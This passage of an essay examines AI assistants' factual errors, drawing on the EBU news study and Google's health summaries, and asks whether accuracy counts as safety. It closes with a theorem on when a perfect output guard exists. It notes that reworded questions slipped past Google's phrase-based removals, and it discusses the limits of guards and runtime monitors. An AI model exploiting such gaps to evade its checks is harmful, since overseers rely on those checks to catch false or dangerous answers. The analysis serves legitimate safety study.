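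The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant had written each one. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact and opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. A problem counted as significant if it had a material effect, for instance an inaccuracy that could mislead a reader.

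| Problem | Share of answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any of the five | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Context | 14% |

Most news reports quote the 45% figure, but much of it comes from sourcing problems, including answers with no link, so it isn't an error rate. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were below 25%. The four had almost equal rates of accuracy problems, at 18% to 22%.

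Many of the errors involved outdated information. Several assistants named Francis as the current Pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Another Copilot answer, based on a 2006 BBC article, described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way. A grounding check might have accepted that statement, because the article presumably supported it.

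Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the city council, but the journalists couldn't find the quoted words anywhere.

The test has limitations. Public broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience, so they aren't neutral judges, although project teams checked every significant issue that the journalists reported. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. All four products have also changed since mid-2025.

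The models were already improving then. The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and among the answers the BBC evaluated, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%.

The test gives limited information about which checks were running. All four assistants could search the web, and Google had been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024. Gemini had the highest share of significant issues, but watermarking isn't meant to prevent them. The assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, so whatever filters they had blocked almost nothing. The EBU doesn't report whether the companies compared finished answers with their sources.

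No repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures in July. It also reported that 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news.

In another 2026 test, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Also in 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its report on the test, found that many answers were accurate, but some presented old figures as current or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they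 applied everywhere.

The most favourable result concerns propaganda. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, asked questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. These tests used different questions and standards, so they can't show whether the EBU's 20% has gone up or down.

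### Health advice above the search results

Google's AI Overviews reach people who haven't chosen to use a chatbot. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reports that one summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts called this "really dangerous". Many of these patients struggle to keep their weight up, so cutting out fat can harm them.

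Another summary gave normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. A seriously ill person could have concluded from those ranges that they were healthy. Google removed some of the health summaries after the newspaper presented its findings, as Gregory (2026) reports in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*.

Google's removal of the summaries worked much like a word filter. It applied only to specific phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Slightly reworded questions could still produce a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Blocking a question doesn't correct the claim, which can reappear in the answer to a similar question.

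Google told reporters that it doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies. So the company clearly has some form of review after complaints, but it is not publicly known whether any check compared these summaries with medical sources before people read them.

The web pages cited in Google's AI Overviews don't always support the text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) audited the overviews by comparing claims with the pages cited for them. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine lacked support. Some of those claims may still be true, but a reader couldn't confirm them by following the link.

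Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance injures somebody, no record exists outside the company's own systems, users have no channel for reporting the harm, and independent researchers can't measure it. The Guardian found these summaries because its reporters looked for them and asked experts to read them.

### Why companies built these layers first

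Harm filters work without a source document, so a provider can use the same one for a bank, an airline and a school. They also cost little to run. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that moderation classifiers are modular and easy to update, which suits companies that use them at very large scale.

Law pushed in the same direction. Companies face specific duties on child sexual abuse material, personal data and, in the EU, the marking of AI text, and each corresponds to a scan that a provider can build once and apply everywhere. The law on false statements is usually more general, as with the duty of reasonable care in the Air Canada case. It doesn't prescribe a particular check, and often takes effect only after somebody has lost money and complained.

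Reputation probably mattered just as much. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because it was posting racist messages. Anyone who saw a screenshot of those messages could tell what was wrong with them. A screenshot of "A checking account with us has no fees" wouldn't embarrass anyone, because a stranger wouldn't know that the bank charges $10 a month.

### Safety or product quality

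A developer could object that none of this is a safety failure. On this view, a wrong fee is a product defect, like a misprint in a brochure, and the people who maintain the product should fix it, while safety teams concentrate on threats, abuse and dangerous instructions. If "safety" covered every mistake, the word would lose its meaning, and a safety team that also had to deal with fees might give less attention to suicide.

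Separating harm filters from fact checks makes practical sense because they need different data, tests and tolerances for error. Even the EBU, which is very critical of the assistants, lists accuracy separately from safety when it calls for standards of "safety, accuracy and transparency".

The Air Canada case fits this view well. The mistake cost one customer a few hundred dollars, the ordinary law on careless statements covered it, and the airline said it had noted the problem to update the chatbot. The bank chatbot's reply is similar. A customer who loses $120 can complain and get a refund, and the reason to correct the chatbot is clear without a theory of AI safety.

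The health summaries are more than a quality problem. Advice that leads a cancer patient to eat too little can shorten the patient's life, and a refund can't undo that. The advice is polite and contains no instructions for violence or self-harm, so nothing in its wording distinguishes it from good advice. It is dangerous only because it is false. A company that treats accuracy only as a quality issue would have no safety check for this answer, even though it is more dangerous than most of the insults its filters block.

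Errors in the news answers vary in how much harm they do. Naming the wrong Pope is harmless for nearly everyone, but an error about how or when to vote can cause people to lose their vote. Meta includes election misinformation and defamation in Llama Guard's list of harms, so at least one large provider already treats some false statements as a safety matter.

It is better to sort answers by what happens to a person who believes them. A company can leave answers about the price of a checking account to its product team, provided that somebody there compares them with the fee list. For medicine doses, voting rules or emergency advice, it should test accuracy as seriously as it tests for threats. It should also avoid telling customers that an answer has "passed all safety checks" when none of the checks covered its accuracy, because just over a third of UK adults already say they completely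 trust AI to summarise information accurately, according to BBC research cited by the EBU.

### Can a perfect guard exist?

Better engineering could improve all these layers, but a mathematical result from November 2026 limits how much. Amer and colleagues define a policy as a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the answer, then blocks or passes the answer. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden answer and no others.

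For a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect guard provably exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for any text and in a finite number of steps, whether the text breaks the policy.

Half of the proof is easy. If such an algorithm exists, a developer can use it as the guard. For the other half, suppose that somebody has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden:

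1. They run the model with every possible combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it produces the text. This must happen eventually, because the model can produce any text.
2. They give the guard that prompt and that text.
3. The guard is perfect, so its verdict is correct.

These steps work for any text, so together they are the algorithm that the definition requires.

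If a policy is undecidable, every guard gets infinitely many texts wrong. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of exceptions would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Stacking guards doesn't avoid the problem, because several programs that together reach one verdict are a single program.

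Some policies are decidable, such as a list of banned phrases, because software can search a text for each phrase. A policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable if the statements can use both addition and multiplication, which follows from Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s. The policy is decidable if the statements can use only addition. Amer and colleagues don't claim that every policy about false statements is undecidable.

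No guard can always tell from a program's code whether the program will perform a harmful action. But a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees each action just before it happens and can stop it. For a bank whose AI agent can move money, this favours checking each transfer when the agent attempts it over judging the agent's code in advance.

The theorem also has an exception for chatbots with a maximum answer length. Such a chatbot can produce only a finite number of texts, so a perfect guard exists in principle. It could be an enormous list with a verdict for each text. If the policy is undecidable, however, no general method can build the right guard for every length limit.

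Amer and colleagues don't conclude that guardrails are ineffective in real products. Their result sets no minimum for a guard's average error rate, because infinitely many mistakes can all involve texts that almost never occur. For any policy and any pattern of use, some guard lets no forbidden text through and blocks permitted text as rarely as anyone likes. It passes a finite list of acceptable answers that covers nearly everything the model writes in practice, and blocks the rest. OpenAI's suggestion that applications return validated material is similar. For example, a bank that gets mostly the same questions about fees could probably cover many of them with approved answers.

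The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the wrong fee gets through, since the bank could probably catch it with a source check that vendors already sell.

For policies that depend on meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate instead of promising that a system will never produce a given kind of output. A bank could require that, in ordinary customer use, no more than one in 10,000 answers about fees gives a wrong price, and it could name the person who reviews the failures. To know whether it had met that standard, the bank would have to check a large sample of the chatbot's answers against the current fee list.
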